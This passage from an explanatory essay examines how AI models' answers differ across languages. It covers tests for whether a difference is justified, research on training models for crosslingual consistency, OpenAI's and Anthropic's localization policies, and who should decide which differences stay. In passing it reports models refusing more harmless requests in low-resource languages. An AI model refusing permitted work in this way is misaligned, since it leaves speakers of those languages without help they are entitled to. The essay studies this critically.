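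3. Does it track a real local difference? The developer should be able to name the law, guideline, institution or custom that explains it.
4. Who bears the cost? A difference is harder to defend if speakers of one language get less information or protection, especially if they can't switch to another.
5. Would the users endorse it? They should know what speakers of other languages get before they answer.

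The incomplete election answers in Spanish fail this test. The gap is too large to be noise, it affects content, and differences in voting rules don't explain it. It also leaves Spanish-speaking voters without information they would surely want. The refusal gap in low-resource languages is also far too large to be noise, and it doesn't reflect any local need. It gives speakers of those languages weaker protection from harmful answers and more refusals of harmless requests. Claude's warmth in Hindi and rigor in Russian are real differences and partly a matter of manner, but nobody has yet shown whether they fit local norms, whether they lead to worse decisions, or whether speakers of those languages approve of them.

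The third question needs care because almost any difference can be linked to something local. When a model describes China's government more favourably in Chinese than in other languages, the difference reflects the Chinese text it learned from. But the user asked how China is governed, which doesn't depend on how that text is worded. To justify a difference in content, the developer has to point to a local difference in the facts the answer describes.

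Users' approval is also hard to measure. The founder may give a flattering reply a high rating, then change his mind when he learns that the model warned a Russian speaker about the rent. Anthropic proposes interviewing users about their wellbeing, their trust in Claude and the quality of their decisions, and comparing the results with the values Claude expresses. These interviews would be more informative than ratings, especially if the company repeated them after users had acted on the advice.

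### What happens when developers train for consistency

A developer who decides that a difference is a fault can train the model to remove it. Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Language Models for Crosslingual Consistency*, start from a round trip in which a question is translated into another language, the model answers it in that language, and the answer is translated back. If the model is consistent, each answer is as likely after the round trip as when the model answers directly in the original language.

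Their training has two goals, to bring the model closer to its round-trip answers and to keep it close to its original behaviour. If p(y) is the original probability of answer y in one language and q(y) is its probability after the round trip, the ideal new probability is proportional to

p(y) × q(y)^β

where β sets how strongly the other language pulls on this one. The method doesn't need to know which answer is correct.

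The formula favours whichever language is more confident. Suppose a model is asked for the emergency number, and these are its invented probabilities:

| Answer | English | Hindi | Product | After training (β = 1) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 911 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.36 | 86% |
| 112 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.06 | 14% |

The model now gives the same answers in both languages, but it usually tells Hindi speakers to dial the American emergency number instead of India's, which is 112.

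On questions with one right answer, favouring the answers a model is more confident in tends to help, because models are usually less confident in their wrong answers. Liu and colleagues tested nine models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on three tests covering 26 languages in total. In one experiment, they trained models on general knowledge questions in 12 languages at once. For the five models in their main comparison, a consistency score based on how each model ranks the possible answers rose by 2.7 to 10.6 points. Accuracy also rose, by 0.5 to 9.6 points outside English and 0.4 to 7.5 points in English.

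The gains were largest on simple facts, such as the capital of Italy. Pairing English with one other language at a time raised consistency on these facts by 12 to 17 points and accuracy in languages other than English by 12 to 18. After training on 390 microeconomics questions, one model also became about 11 points more consistent on other subjects, such as anatomy and mathematics.

But English speakers sometimes paid for the improvement. On a test of common-sense reasoning, one model lost 2.5 points in English. The results for English and Swahili show how much depends on which language has to move:

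| Training setting | Consistency score (49.4 before) | Change in Swahili accuracy | Change in English accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Equal pull in both directions | 59.2 | +2.3 | −4.8 |
| English pulled strongly towards Swahili | 59.5 | +0.2 | −11.7 |
| Swahili pulled strongly towards English | 56.6 | +4.2 | about 0 |

The setting with the highest consistency was the worst for accuracy. A developer who looked only at agreement between languages would have chosen it.

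All three tests use translated English questions with the same answer key in every language, so they can show that training repairs inconsistent facts but can't detect the loss of a correct local answer. Liu and colleagues warn that enforcing consistency too strictly "risks erasing legitimate language-specific and culture-specific variation", and they ask future researchers to separate such variation from faults. Their warning is plausible because Han and colleagues found that earlier methods made models worse on local questions.

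Resck and colleagues trained models to answer everyday cultural questions more consistently across languages, using questions that have no single right answer. Their method asks a model each question in eight languages, takes the most common answer, and trains the model to prefer it in all eight. Agreement rose from 0.31 to 0.41 for Qwen2.5 3B and from 0.58 to 0.66 for Gemma 2 27B, and the models largely kept their cultural knowledge and their ability to follow a stated identity. But the most common answer can come from only two of the eight languages, so being the most common doesn't show that users want it.

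A safer approach would be to state the user's country in the training questions. The developer could then train the model to give residents of India one emergency number and residents of the United States another, whatever language they use. Answers would then depend on the user's country rather than the language, which supporters of both positions should welcome.

### What developers say may vary

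OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, ranks rules by what can override them. The lowest-ranked rules, called guidelines, are defaults that a model may drop when the context suggests it. In OpenAI's consumer products, such as ChatGPT, localization (adjusting a model to a place) may override only guidelines, except to comply with the law. OpenAI encourages companies that build products on its models to follow the same principle but doesn't require it.

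On moral questions such as whether euthanasia should be legal, the model should generally describe laws, social norms and cultural perspectives without taking a side. It should clearly state that fundamental violations of human rights, such as genocide and slavery, are wrong. This resembles the domain proposal but adds a third group of moral questions on which the answer must not vary.

OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) allows localization to affect language or tone but not the substance or balance of the facts. If a law forces the company to leave something out, ChatGPT should tell the user in each affected response what kind of information is missing and why. OpenAI is testing a version of ChatGPT for students in Estonia that follows local curricula and teaching methods. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) list an August 2026 revision of the Model Spec, and none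 of the changes they name concerns localization.

OpenAI's localization statement offers a usable standard for judging differences. For example, OpenAI counts an answer about Tiananmen Square that leaves out the 1989 massacre as a violation, so the same omission in Chinese would be a fault even if some readers preferred it. But the statement covers deliberate changes, and most of the differences that researchers find are accidental. It also doesn't explain how OpenAI checks that the substance stays the same when only the language changes.

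Anthropic has measured the differences but has no rule for judging them. It says it did not choose them deliberately, and it suggests measuring a model's values before and after release to catch unexpected changes. Without a rule, the company could use such a check to detect a change but not to decide whether to reverse it.

### Who should decide

A developer makes the final choice about its own model, but the principles it writes can reflect a particular culture. Pourdavood argues that the principles Anthropic used to train Claude come mainly from Western liberal thought, and that this may reinforce a Western slant already in the training text. He compared Claude Sonnet 4's answers with those of people in 90 countries, using survey questions on which countries disagree most. Claude's answers correlated most strongly with those from Germany (0.86), the Netherlands and New Zealand, and the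 United States ranked 14th. When users named their country while asking for advice, Claude rarely told them that the answer depended on their culture or values. Across all the advice he collected, it did so in 3.5% of replies.

Pourdavood also found that Claude's answers to 31 of 47 questions fell outside the range of national averages, and he describes these as positions that "no human population holds". The finding is less extreme than it sounds, because he compares one model's answers with averages rather than with individual people's answers. Claude rated the justifiability of homosexuality 10 out of 10, while the highest national average was 9.02. A country can hardly average 9.02 unless many of its people also choose 10.

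His study doesn't show that the written principles caused the pattern, since he couldn't separate their effect from that of the training text or other stages of training. He also tested older models, and the principles he examined predate Claude's current constitution. But his broader point, that people wrote the principles and a different group might have written others, doesn't depend on these results.

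Whether it is bad for Claude to give the same advice in Bangladesh as in Sweden depends on one's view of ethics. Pourdavood notes that a universalist would welcome it, because everyone gets advice based on equality and individual autonomy. A pluralist would object that the same advice can have different consequences in the two countries. Meeting this objection doesn't require Claude to endorse harmful customs, only to help people deal with the circumstances they face.

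A developer can't stay out of such disputes entirely. OpenAI says that if it trained models to choose which instructions to obey based on its own view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". But OpenAI already made a moral judgement when it decided that slavery has one acceptable answer and euthanasia has several, even if most people would agree with it.

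Governments could also help decide which differences are acceptable. OpenAI says governments want AI systems they can build with the company, not just translations. A health ministry is the right authority on its own screening schedule, and a school system on its curriculum. But a government that controls the press may also want to control what a model says about that government, so it shouldn't have authority over facts about its own record.

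Users have the best claim to decide on manner, because they know how a reply sounds in their language. But speakers of one language may disagree about values as much as speakers of different languages do, and a majority vote among Spanish speakers would leave the minority with a model that reflects values they don't share. Anthropic once had about 1,000 people, all Americans, help write principles for a model. By some measures the result was less biased than the version its researchers wrote, but consulting people in only one country doesn't resolve disagreements about values either.

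A developer could sensibly leave questions of fact to the relevant experts and institutions, and questions of manner to native speakers from several countries. On values, it could consult the same speakers but protect individual choice by having the model present the main views and let users say which considerations matter to them. It would also help if developers published the differences they decided to keep and the reason for each. A Hindi speaker could then learn that Claude is deliberately warmer in Hindi, and object if she would prefer more rigor.
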